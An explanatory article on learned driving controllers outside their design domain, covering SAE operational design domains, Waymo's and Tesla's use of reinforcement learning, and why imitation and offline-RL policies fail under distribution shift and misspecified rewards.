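# Reinforcement-learning controllers outside their design domain: automated driving and other safety-critical uses

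## What does it mean for a learned controller to be outside its design domain?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions, such as a thermostat or the software that steers a driverless car. Engineers used to write all controllers by hand. With a learned controller, a computer learns how to map measurements to actions from recorded examples or practice, and the result is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read. Learned controllers now drive cars on public roads, and companies and researchers are trying them in hospitals, factories and aircraft. Their makers build and test them for a limited range of conditions, called the design domain. This limit matters because a neural network returns an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training, and the action itself may give no sign that anything is wrong.

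### How a controller learns to drive

Take a controller that sets a car's speed in bad weather. Guo (2025), in *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, trained one in a driving simulator by reinforcement learning (RL), which means training by trial and error. At each moment such a controller receives a description of its situation, the state: the car's speed, say, the distance at which its camera can detect an obstacle, and the slope and slipperiness of the road. It then takes an action, such as braking or accelerating. The function that maps states to actions is the policy. After each action the training program issues a number, the reward. Guo's scheme encourages higher speeds in safe conditions and penalises collisions, and a stripped-down reward function of that kind could read

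r = v / v_max − C · c

where v is the car's speed, v_max the speed limit, c equals 1 if the car collides during that step and 0 otherwise, and C is a penalty of the engineer's choosing. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole drive, usually with a discount that shrinks later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

RL searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and one step per second, a reward one minute away counts for about 55 per cent of an immediate one. No one specifies the right speed for the controller. It has to learn this by trial and error, which includes driving too fast and crashing, so much of this training takes place in simulation.

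Imitation learning does not use a reward. Engineers record what human drivers did in many situations and adjust the policy until it acts as the drivers did. The recordings contain little about situations the drivers avoided. A hand-written rule needs neither rewards nor recordings. For example, an engineer could program the car to slow down until it can stop within the distance its camera covers. The engineer can work out in advance what that rule will do on an unfamiliar road, provided the measurements it uses are right.

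Real systems often mix these methods. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested two driving agents built by imitation learning. One maps the camera image and a navigation command directly to an action. The other uses a network to extract a few explicit quantities from the image, then chooses an action based on them. If a car using the second agent crashes, the network may have extracted the wrong quantities, or the decision step may have chosen a bad action from correct ones. Neither error would involve RL. Guo cites research that attributes about 52 per cent of the occasions on which automated vehicles fell back to perception-level errors, such as faulty positioning and misjudged objects. The failure of a learned system is therefore not enough to show that RL was the cause, and public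 incident reports seldom contain enough detail to establish that it was.

### The operational design domain

For road vehicles, the design domain is formally called the operational design domain (ODD). The term and its definition come from J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, published by the engineers' association SAE International. SAE (2021) defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

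The same document sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system cannot go on | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
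| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

In everyday usage, "driver assistance" also covers Level 2, where the system steers and brakes while a human must supervise. SAE uses the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for Level 3 and above, where the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged.

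A system with a higher automation level can have an easier domain. Driverless airport shuttles have satisfied Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else off their track, whereas a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. SAE therefore holds that an accurate description of a system must give both its level and its ODD. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, contrasts a low-speed shuttle, whose ODD may include pedestrians and cyclists on fixed urban routes, with a motorway system, whose ODD may be limited to a four-lane divided road in dry conditions.

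The manufacturer sets the ODD. According to SAE, its limits generally follow from what the technology can do, but they may also reflect business considerations such as revenue potential and risk management. An ODD therefore states the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the vehicle to operate. It may be based on extensive testing, but J3016 imposes no requirements, and an ODD alone does not show how well the vehicle handles each condition inside it.

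When a Level 4 vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain, or suffers a serious malfunction, the automated driving system has to bring it to a minimal risk condition without human help. SAE defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the circumstances, this may mean stopping in the current lane, pulling off the road or driving back to the depot. Guo points out, however, that a vehicle parked at the roadside for long can disrupt traffic and make rear-end collisions more likely.

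In a critique of this definition, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argued that if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given ADS can manage, then every ADS that reliably stops somehow achieves it, and the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. The Center proposed separating an attainable condition, the best that this ADS can do, from an expected one, the best that a working ADS could do with the same vehicle on the same road. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, and the car halts in a live lane because the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The car has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one, so the ADS has failed. If a blizzard blocks the road for everybody, stopping in the lane meets the expected condition too, because no driver could do better. The proposal requires a boundary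 between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, which the Center concedes is hard to draw. For example, it is unclear whether a brake actuator belongs to the ADS. But unlike SAE's wording, the proposal sets a standard that does not fall when the design is poor.

### Declared, trained and met

The phrase "outside its domain" conflates three sets of conditions: those the maker declares, those in the training data, and those the vehicle meets in use. ISO (2023), a standard on operational design domains (ODDs) for automated driving, already distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", where a vehicle is to operate. The conditions in the training data are a further set, and they are the ones that shape a learned controller's policy.

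A flooded lane shows how the sets can differ. The case is realistic, since the robotaxi operator Waymo has issued a recall over flooded roads. A hypothetical company declares an ODD for its Level 4 taxis that covers mapped streets in one city where the authorities have approved the service, at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, day and night, in dry weather or rain. One evening a drain blocks, and 40 centimetres of water cover the right-hand lane of a mapped street.

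The taxi approaching this water is inside the domain its company declared, because the street is on the map, the speed is legal, and the ODD allows both darkness and rain. The scene is nevertheless outside the training distribution, which is the range of situations on which the policy was trained, together with their frequencies. The company's test cars have recorded thousands of hours of rain, but their drivers turned round at flooded streets, and the simulator represents rain as poorer visibility and less grip, without any depth of water. The network may respond to the water much as it does to wet asphalt, of which it has many examples, and the policy may well drive on. The car must reach a minimal risk condition if it leaves its ODD or a component malfunctions, but neither has happened, so nothing triggers the fallback.

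The company could amend its declaration to exclude standing water. The flooded lane would then be outside the ODD, and the taxi would have to stop short of it. But the policy would be unchanged, and the amendment would protect passengers only if the vehicle could recognise deep water from its reflective surface. SAE leaves the ADS to determine when a change in conditions, such as rain or faded lane markings, calls for the fallback. Those same conditions impair the equipment that must detect that the vehicle has left its ODD.

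The reverse can also happen. The same company may have trained its policy on years of motorway driving with safety drivers on board, but left motorways out of the ODD to avoid the liability. If a map error sends a taxi up a slip road onto the motorway, the vehicle is outside its declared domain even though its policy is dealing with familiar traffic. This breaches the declaration and is a reason to investigate the map, but the policy may still drive well.

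A situation is either in the declared set or not, at least on paper, but the training distribution can cover it to varying degrees. If the company finds one flooded lane among ten million recorded scenes, the training data does include that situation, but the policy stays almost unchanged because one scene contributes so little to the average that training optimises.

### Why a list of conditions runs out

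A longer list of operating conditions would not close the gap, because conditions also occur in combination. Ten variables with five values each give nearly ten million combinations, not counting pedestrians. SAE counts a system as operating as designed only when all the variables meet their criteria at once, but testing each kind of weather and each kind of road separately leaves their combinations untested.

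The entries are also too coarse. "Rain" covers both a drizzle and a cloudburst. On a level road, ignoring reaction time, a car's braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), the car needs 41 metres to stop if μ is 0.5 in the lighter rain, and 68 metres if μ is 0.3 in the heavier rain. If the camera detects obstacles at 50 metres, the car can stop in time only in the lighter rain, although the declared ODD allows both.

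The domain can also be defined by a calculation instead of a list. Guo counts a vehicle as within its ODD while its braking distance is shorter than its detection distance. This is an improvement because the boundary moves with the weather, the slope and the speed, but it covers only the hazard in the formula. A flooded lane may contain no object for the detector to find, in which case the vehicle would still count as within its ODD when it reached the water.

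Sun observed that existing methods neither express the ODD quantitatively nor offer a general way to monitor systems with learned parts. Sun's thesis proposes a more empirical approach, which derives the ODD from tests against stated safety requirements. It demonstrates the process on the two imitation-learning agents in cloud, rain and fog of varying strength, by day, at sunset and at night. The resulting domain is based on evidence, but it covers only the conditions tested, so it includes standing water only if someone thinks to test for it.

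### Changed conditions and wrong objectives

Harm can also occur when a controller is inside every one of these sets. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training distribution, as when the taxi's policy, trained on wet roads, meets a flooded one. Specification failure is harmful behaviour that the stated objective permits or rewards, and it can occur without any change in conditions. Suppose the policy has trained extensively in fog and now makes a ten-minute drive through it. Under the reward function given earlier, with one reward per second and no discount, driving at the speed limit earns 600 and driving at half the limit earns 300. If the engineer has set the collision penalty C at 1,000 and the slow drive is free of risk, the fast drive has the higher expected return as long as its chance of a collision is below 30 per cent. A policy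 that drives through the fog at the speed limit is then doing what its training rewarded. For even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision to outweigh the gain from driving faster, C would have to exceed 300 million. Training on flooded streets may correct the distribution shift, but more training in fog will not make the policy slow down if the reward stays the same.

The same distinctions apply outside road traffic, though the terms differ. For a policy that recommends drug doses, the design domain is a patient population. If the policy was trained on the records of adults in intensive care, a child is outside its training distribution, whether or not the product's label permits its use in children. In an industrial plant, the design domain is a range of temperatures, loads and raw materials. A worn valve can move the process outside the training distribution while every variable specified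 in the design domain stays within its limits.

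## Which automated vehicles are trained by reinforcement learning?

Waymo and Tesla both say they use reinforcement learning (RL) to train their driving software. Waymo runs Level 4 robotaxis, with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as driver assistance that a human must supervise, and it also operates robotaxis, some of them unsupervised. Both companies combine RL with other kinds of training. In these accounts, neither company gives its reward functions or any measurement of how its cars would drive without RL.

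### Imitation first, then practice

Developers who use RL for driving usually begin with imitation learning, training the policy on recordings of human drivers, because a policy with random initial parameters would keep leaving the simulated road within seconds and rarely reach a junction. Once the policy can keep to its lane and stop at lights, they train it with RL in simulation, where its own actions determine what it meets next, including near-crashes.

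RL can undo some of what the policy learned from people, for instance if an odd manoeuvre happens to earn a high reward in the simulator. A common precaution is to charge the policy for departing from its imitation-trained version. Training then maximises

J = E[G] − β · D(π, π₀)

where E[G] is the expected return, π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy after imitation, D measures how much their action probabilities differ, and β sets the price of a difference. If β is very large, the car goes on driving like the people in the recordings, faults included. If β is zero, only the reward counts. Waymo's and Tesla's descriptions do not go into this much detail, and neither spells out the order of all the training stages.

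### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

According to Waymo's December 2025 company post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the training involves three learned systems. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator produces the world around it, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo builds all three from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Part of this network combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for quick reactions. Another part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane is clear.

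The RL takes place in what Waymo calls the inner loop. Suppose the Simulator presents a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway. The Driver receives the scene and chooses a path, perhaps braking gently. The Simulator then produces the next scene, including the surrounding cars' responses, and the Driver chooses again. The Driver collects rewards and penalties, and the RL algorithm adjusts the Driver's parameters so that actions followed by higher returns become more likely. Waymo does not give the formula that turns the Critic's evaluation into a reward. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, adds that the Critic checks safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable its braking feels. Braking hard for the car cutting across the freeway could score well on safety and badly on comfort, so the weight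 of each would matter a great deal if both entered the reward.

Waymo argues that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk may remain because the Driver, Simulator and Critic share a foundation model. If that model represents deep water as wet asphalt, the Driver may enter the water, the Simulator may show the car crossing safely, and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo has other checks, including real driving data and human engineers who work on the most complex cases. It presents the shared model as a strength because improving it can benefit all three systems.

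The simulated traffic has to respond to the Driver, or the rewards will be wrong. In a replay of a recorded drive, the other cars repeat their original movements whatever the Driver does. If both the Driver and a recorded car 20 metres behind it are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the Driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the replayed car keeps its speed and hits the Driver after about 3.2 seconds, since ½ × 4 × 3.2² is roughly 20. A real driver would probably have braked too, so the Driver would receive a penalty for a sensible action. Over many episodes, it could learn not to brake when someone is close behind. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other cars react, and calls this feedback essential for RL. The reactions must also be realistic, because a policy trained among simulated drivers who always give way will learn to push in.

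The Simulator is also limited by the range of scenes it can produce, which are generated by the Waymo World Model. According to Waymo's announcement, the company adapted this model from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo then trained the adapted model to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene through the car's driving actions, the layout of roads and traffic, or a written prompt. They can rerun a recorded drive with a different action, for example to find out whether the Driver could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can also request scenes that the fleet has never recorded, such as the flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture in one of Waymo's demonstrations.

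Such scenes could help with the flooded lane described earlier, where the hypothetical company's simulator did not model water depth. For RL, though, the simulator must get a flood's effects right as well as its appearance, including the depth at which the car stalls, because the reward depends on those effects. Waymo does not mention RL in the announcement, so it is unclear which of these scenes, if any, its Driver has trained on.

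The full-size models are too large to run in a car. Waymo therefore adapts the foundation model into a large "teacher" for each of the three roles and distils each teacher into a smaller "student". In distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. A standard version minimises

L = E[ Σₐ π_T(a|s) · log( π_T(a|s) / π_S(a|s) ) ]

where π_T(a|s) and π_S(a|s) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to action a in state s, and E averages over the training states. The loss is zero when the two agree everywhere. If the teacher gives braking a probability of 90 per cent and the student gives it 60, training moves the student towards 90.

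The student needs no reward to learn from the teacher, so it can acquire behaviour that the teacher learned by RL without being trained by RL itself. Waymo does not specify whether it applies RL to the teacher, the student or both, so the network in the car may have acquired RL-trained behaviour only through the teacher.

In an outer loop, the Critic searches records of real driverless trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. This resembles imitation learning, but the Driver copies corrections instead of recordings of an expert. Waymo then tests the new Driver in simulation and releases it only after confirming, under its safety framework, that it poses no unreasonable risk. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving, but its driverless cars have since supplied far more data. Waymo also lists RL among the techniques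 behind the separate onboard layer that checks the Driver's proposed paths.

### Tesla's reinforcement-learning stage

Tesla has published much less. In one sentence of its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, Tesla states that FSD v14.3, launched in April, came with an upgraded RL stage of training to handle rare "long-tail" cases better. In the release notes, which appear in full in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla attributes better handling of small animals to RL training on harder examples and to added rewards for "proactive safety". It attributes better handling of complex traffic lights to hard RL examples from the Tesla fleet.

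Harder examples change the training distribution, so that difficult scenes with animals count for more in the average return. Added rewards change the objective. Under a reward function that penalises only collisions, a car that misses a cat by a hand's breadth at full speed scores better than one that slows down in good time. An engineer could correct this by adding a term such as

−k · max(0, 3 − T)

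where T is the number of seconds until the car would reach the animal at its present speed, and k sets the size of the penalty. At 10 metres per second and a distance of 20 metres, T is 2 and the penalty is k. If the car slows to 5 metres per second at that distance, T is 4 and the penalty disappears. This formula is only an illustration, as Tesla does not give its own.

Harder examples address distribution shift, and a new reward addresses specification failure. Tesla applied both at once, so an improvement around animals would not show which problem the earlier version had. The same release included a better vision encoder (the part of the network that processes camera images) and a rewritten compiler that Tesla credits with 20 per cent faster reactions. A car that now brakes sooner for a cat may have learned better behaviour, or it may recognise the cat earlier. Tesla gives no separate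 figure for the effect of RL.

The RL items reappear unchanged in the notes for v14.3.4, which the Tesla app company Tessie reproduces in *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026). The general item about the RL stage was still in the notes for v14.3.7 on 1 August, as reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026). Tesla carries old items forward into new notes, so the repetition is not evidence of further RL upgrades.

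In the June notes, Tesla added that it had unified the model behind FSD, its robotaxis and Actually Smart Summon, which moves a car at low speed to its owner. A network trained partly with RL would then drive customers' cars under human supervision and robotaxis without it. Tesla said unsupervised rides were already available in Austin, Dallas and Houston in April. In SAE's terms, the same policy would be part of a Level 2 system in a customer's car and part of an automated driving system in an unsupervised robotaxi. However, the two fleets do not always run the same version. Tesla tested V15 in its robotaxis for months before customers received it, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*.

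Tesla began releasing V15 to customers in November 2026 and wrote that it had upgraded every part of the driving network. None of the changes that techAU lists concerns RL. But the list paraphrases Tesla's notes and covers what the car does, such as avoiding deep standing water, more than how Tesla trained it, so it is weak evidence that RL now plays a smaller part. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, which it credits to a vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company does not share the baseline.

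Tesla also uses distillation. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes FSD v14 lite, which distils the driving behaviour of the v14 series into a version for cars with older cameras and computers. These cars may therefore behave in ways that another network learned through RL.

### Other developers

News coverage often classifies driving software by its architecture, which does not show how a company trained it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* groups Tesla with Wayve and Waabi as developers of "end-to-end" networks, which take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands. Such a network can learn by imitation, by RL or by both. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. He was objecting to the architecture, not to RL, which Waymo also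 uses.

| Company and system | Role of RL | Other training described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Driver | Practice in closed-loop simulation, with rewards and penalties | Manual and driverless driving data, corrected behaviour, distillation | Waymo, company post |
| Tesla FSD v14.3 | A stage of training, with hard examples from the fleet and added safety rewards | Rare events from the fleet | Tesla, shareholder update; release notes in Electrek |
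| Tesla FSD v14 lite | Not stated | Distillation from the v14 series | Tesla, shareholder update |
| Tesla FSD V15 | Not stated | Internet videos for the vision encoder, fleet route preferences for navigation | techAU, summary of release notes |
| Wayve and Waabi | Not stated | Not stated; both build end-to-end networks | Axios, news report |

"Not stated" describes only the source in that row, and the company may still use RL. Nvidia, Baidu and several Chinese carmakers also develop automated driving, so the full list of companies that use RL is probably longer.

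### Tracing a crash to the training

A policy trained by RL normally stops learning before it reaches the road. Developers freeze its parameters because they want the network in traffic to be the one they tested, and because learning by trial and error near other road users would be unacceptable. Waymo releases a retrained Driver only after a safety review, while Tesla trains its networks in data centres and ships numbered versions. Since June, Tesla drivers have been able to select a reason after they take over from FSD. Their answers may help Tesla improve a later version, but the car keeps its current policy. V15 remembers a speed camera if the driver cancels the slowdown there twice, but it could do this with a stored list of locations, without changing the network.

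A frozen policy can repeat its mistakes. If a car misjudges a flooded street, it may well do so again an hour later, and so may every other car running the same version of the policy, until the company issues an update or keeps its cars away from that street.

The network that made the mistake still exists after a crash, so investigators can test it. To find out whether RL caused the crash, the developer could reconstruct the scene and run it with two saved copies of the policy, one from before the RL stage and one from after. If only the later copy crashes, RL probably introduced the fault. If both crash, the fault was there before, perhaps in the perception or the imitation data, and RL failed to remove it. An outsider would need the saved copies to run this test, and the reward function to know whether the objective had favoured the dangerous action.

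Waymo's posts and Tesla's release notes do not link any road incident to RL, but companies are unlikely to report such a finding in product announcements. Tesla's v14.3 notes say that it "mitigated" minor tailgating, but they leave the cause open. The tailgating would look the same to the driver in front whether the policy copied it from human drivers, a reward for making progress encouraged it, or the camera system overestimated the gap.

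## Why do learned policies fail in conditions they were not trained on?

A learned policy works best in situations that resemble its training. A policy that copies human drivers may make small errors that gradually take it away from the recorded situations, or it may rely on a cue that merely accompanied the right action. A policy trained by RL on recorded data tends to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in those data. A policy trained in a simulator has practised on roads that differ from real ones. RL can fix some of these weaknesses but introduces others.

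### Small errors add up

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of a human driver, but when the policy drives, its own actions lead it to states the human may not have reached. If it steers slightly too far right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the human ever drove. The recordings contain few examples of recovering from that position, so the policy's next error is likely to be larger.

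In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a limit on the damage. Suppose a policy makes T decisions, and each one costs 0 if the car is doing what a good driver would do and at most 1 otherwise. In states like those in the recordings, the policy errs with probability ε. Its first error therefore comes at decision t with a probability of at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers, and all T − t + 1 decisions from then on cost 1. The expected cost is at most

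εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

A 30-second drive at ten decisions per second involves 300 decisions. With ε = 0.001, the policy has a 74 per cent chance of completing the drive without an error, but the bound T²ε is 90, out of a maximum possible cost of 300. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound. Some versions of the bound include an extra factor of 2, which would make it 180 here, but they also grow with T².

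Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") in 2011. The engineer lets the policy drive, records the states it reaches, asks an expert what to do in each, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the policy. After several rounds, the data include examples of steering back from the kerb. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states it reaches by itself, and each error adds at most 1 to the total loss because the next decision can correct it, the expected total loss is at most Tε, or 0.3 in the same example.

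Both conditions are hard to meet. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve when the states include those the policy reaches through its own mistakes. If the car needs 20 decisions to get back into its lane, the bound rises from 0.3 to 6, and after a collision the car may be unable to return. DAgger also needs an expert who can judge thousands of awkward situations that no good driver would have got into.

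Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, do without this expert. Their policy drives in a simulator, and an RL algorithm rewards it for staying close to the path that a human took in the same scene. At each time step the reward is

r = 0.7 · exp(−d / 3k) + 0.3 · exp(−|v − v′| / 4)

where d is the distance between the policy's car and the human's car at that moment, k is how far the human's car moved during the step, and v and v′ are the two cars' speeds in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1. If the speeds match but the car is off by the distance the human covers in one step, the reward falls to about 0.8. The simulation stops, with a penalty, if the car hits something, leaves the road or departs too far from the recording. The objective is still imitation, but the policy now learns from states that its own actions produced.

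The team trained one small network in different ways and tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. The other cars are either replayed from the recordings or "reactive", which here means they follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training of the same network | Standard test, replayed | Standard test, reactive | Hard test, replayed | Hard test, reactive |
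|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 53.64 | 32.36 | 17.06 | 19.50 |
| Copying combined with RL for safety | 77.19 | 78.05 | 66.05 | 65.35 |
| RL with a reward for staying near the human's path | 90.38 | 86.51 | 76.68 | 74.50 |

The combined method in the middle row comes from Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes it as optimising the likelihood of the expert's actions and a reward together. Training with the path-based reward scored 53 to 55 points higher than copying in the reactive test across network sizes from 112,000 to 8.7 million parameters, so a larger network did not make up for a lack of practice.

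The 32.36 is a low baseline, however, because the copied network had none of the aids that imitation specialists use, such as training examples in which the car starts slightly out of position. Flow Planner, the best imitation planner in the comparison, scores 83.31, so the new method leads the state of the art by about three points. Its advantage is clearer when the car executes commands inaccurately, which causes the kind of drift that the T² bound describes. When Canevaro and colleagues added substantial random errors to steering and acceleration, their policy scored above 82 and Diffusion Planner scored nearly 40, although half of Diffusion Planner's training examples contained artificial disturbances.

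### Copying a cue instead of a cause

A policy can also fail because of causal confusion, which means it has learned from a cue that accompanied the right action but did not cause it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave a well-known example in 2019. Suppose the training images show the car's dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network that copies the driver can predict braking very well from the lamp alone. On the road, the lamp lights up only when the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the lamp does not start braking.

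The car's own motion can act as such a cue. If drivers in the recordings repeat their previous action 98 per cent of the time, a policy that always repeats the last action is 98 per cent accurate on those recordings without using any information about the road. It would fail whenever the driver needs to change action. Canevaro and colleagues cite a finding consistent with this explanation, that Diffusion Planner scores nearly ten points lower in simulated driving when it receives more information about its own car's motion. The same information helped their own policy, whose actions during training determined the situations it faced next.

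More recordings do not necessarily remove the confusion, since the lamp lights up in all of them. Researchers can look for it by altering the supposed cause and checking whether the action changes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with six publicly released driving policies in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They took real camera images with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two altered versions, one with the pedestrian erased and one darkened to resemble night. As a check, they ran a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in all the originals, 8.5 per cent of the erased versions and 89.9 per cent of the darkened ones. They then compared the paths that each policy planned for the next 2.5 seconds.

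In one part of the study, Yang and colleagues used 246 scenes from Singapore and fed the policies different speeds for the car. In 787 combinations of policy, scene and speed, the policy's plan came within a metre of the pedestrian when the policy could not see them. Showing the pedestrian to the policy should have changed these plans. The researchers counted a response as avoidance if the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9 per cent) did both.

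Five of the six policies had trained on data of this kind, so unfamiliar conditions cannot explain most of this result. The sixth, SimLingo, had trained in a simulator. The test is limited because no car carried out the plans, so a policy that would have braked half a second later received no credit. It is also artificial to combine an image from a stationary car with an input speed of 8 metres per second.

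Darkening the image changed the plans more than erasing the pedestrian did. On another set of images, from Boston and Singapore, erasing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening did, depending on the policy. In the dark, three policies planned to drive faster, DiffusionDrive by 37 per cent, and to pass closer to the pedestrian. According to the titles of the papers that introduced them, DiffusionDriveV2 and AutoVLA were trained partly with RL. They scored 0.10 and 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much seeing the pedestrian improves safety, while the recorded human paths scored 0.57. RL evidently did not give these two policies a human-like response to pedestrians, though the six policies differ in too many ways for a fair test of RL.

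### Moving to a new city

In 2020, Angelos Filos and colleagues released CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving tasks with features missing from the training data, such as roundabouts and hills. They reported that planners trained by imitation often failed on these tasks. A planner that scores well on familiar roads may therefore drive poorly in a new town, and its benchmark score does little to predict this.

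Yang and colleagues tested how well a diagnosis of driving policies made in one city holds in another. They studied the policies on 88 images from Boston, where traffic keeps to the right, and wrote down seven predictions before analysing 148 images from Singapore, where it keeps to the left. Four predictions held. Darkening the images still mattered more than the pedestrian, SimLingo still collided most often, and the policies kept roughly the same order in how far they planned to drive and how steady their plans were. However, only 60 per cent of the exact values stayed within the confidence intervals from Boston. The two cities also differ in many other ways, so the test cannot show whether left-hand traffic caused any of the changes.

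A policy's rank on the leaderboard of NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded driving, had a correlation of only 0.09 with how often the policy kept clear of pedestrians in Singapore. AutoVLA ranked first over all 783 Singapore scenes but fifth over the 246 with a pedestrian nearby. The apparent safety of some policies might also not last. DiffusionDrive, for example, seldom reached a pedestrian because it planned to cover only half the distance a human would. Seeing the pedestrian had contributed little to that safety, so it could disappear if an engineer made the policy drive at a normal pace in the new city.

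### Overrated actions in recorded data

Offline RL avoids dangerous trial and error by learning from a fixed set of recordings, with a reward function that scores what people did. Unlike imitation, it can in principle find better actions than the recorded ones. But it must then estimate the value of actions that nobody took in that situation, and a simple statistical effect makes this difficult.

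Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 0, and the training program estimates each value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The errors average out to zero, but the largest of the ten is about 1.5 on average. A program that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by about 1.5 on average.

This effect is strongest for rare actions. Suppose nine of the ten actions are common in the recordings, so the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the tenth is rare and its error still has a standard deviation of 1. The tenth action then has the highest estimate about 44 per cent of the time, although it is no better than the rest. Overestimates also accumulate, because the estimated value of an action includes the estimated value of the best action after it. If each of ten successive steps adds an overestimate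 of 1.5, the total reaches 15, ignoring discounting. Ordinary RL would try the tenth action, get a lower reward than predicted and reduce the estimate, but offline RL can't make this correction because it learns only from the recordings.

The usual precautions are to lower the estimate where it is uncertain and to keep the policy close to actions in the data. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) argue in *Beyond Policy Support* that these precautions are insufficient in traffic, because an action that is common overall can be rare in combination with what the other drivers did. They call the loss of support for the combination "interaction distribution shift".

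For example, suppose a recorded driver waited at a merge while a car in the next lane kept its speed. In similar scenes, 60 per cent of drivers waited and 40 per cent merged, so merging is well represented. But when drivers waited, the other car kept its speed in 80 per cent of cases, and when they merged, it did so in only 5 per cent, because it usually made room. If the policy proposes to merge here, the total loss of support is

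ln(0.60 / 0.40) + ln(0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 0.4 + 2.8

The 0.4 measures how unusual merging is, and the 2.8 measures how badly merging fits the other car's behaviour. A check on the policy's own action would detect only the 0.4.

Real trajectories have too many dimensions to compute such probabilities directly, so Selim and colleagues estimate the interaction term with two classifiers. The first distinguishes recorded pairs of trajectories from pairs in which the policy's proposed path has replaced the recorded driver's path. The second makes the same distinction using only the recorded or proposed path, without the other trajectory in the pair. Subtracting the second classifier's output from the first's gives an estimate of the interaction term, and training penalises the policy when this term is too large.

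On nuPlan's hard test with reactive traffic, a policy trained by imitation scored 68.2, unconstrained offline RL scored 70.1, and the constrained version scored 72.9. With replayed traffic, the three were within half a point of one another. This pattern supports the explanation, since the constraint concerns interaction, but scores varied by one or two points between training checkpoints. The gain was also uneven. In the "Nudge Around" category of another benchmark, the constrained policy scored 51.8 and Flow Planner scored 73.0. The team also used the policy to drive a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, but reported only qualitative results.

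The constraint measures an association in the recordings, so it cannot distinguish cases that look alike in the data but have different causes. In the merging example, the other car may have kept its speed because its driver would never yield, which would make merging dangerous, or only because the recorded driver waited, in which case merging would be harmless.

### From the simulator to the road

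In a simulator, a policy can try a rare action and learn that it is bad. But the simulator also introduces errors in how the car responds to its controls, what its sensors detect and how other people behave.

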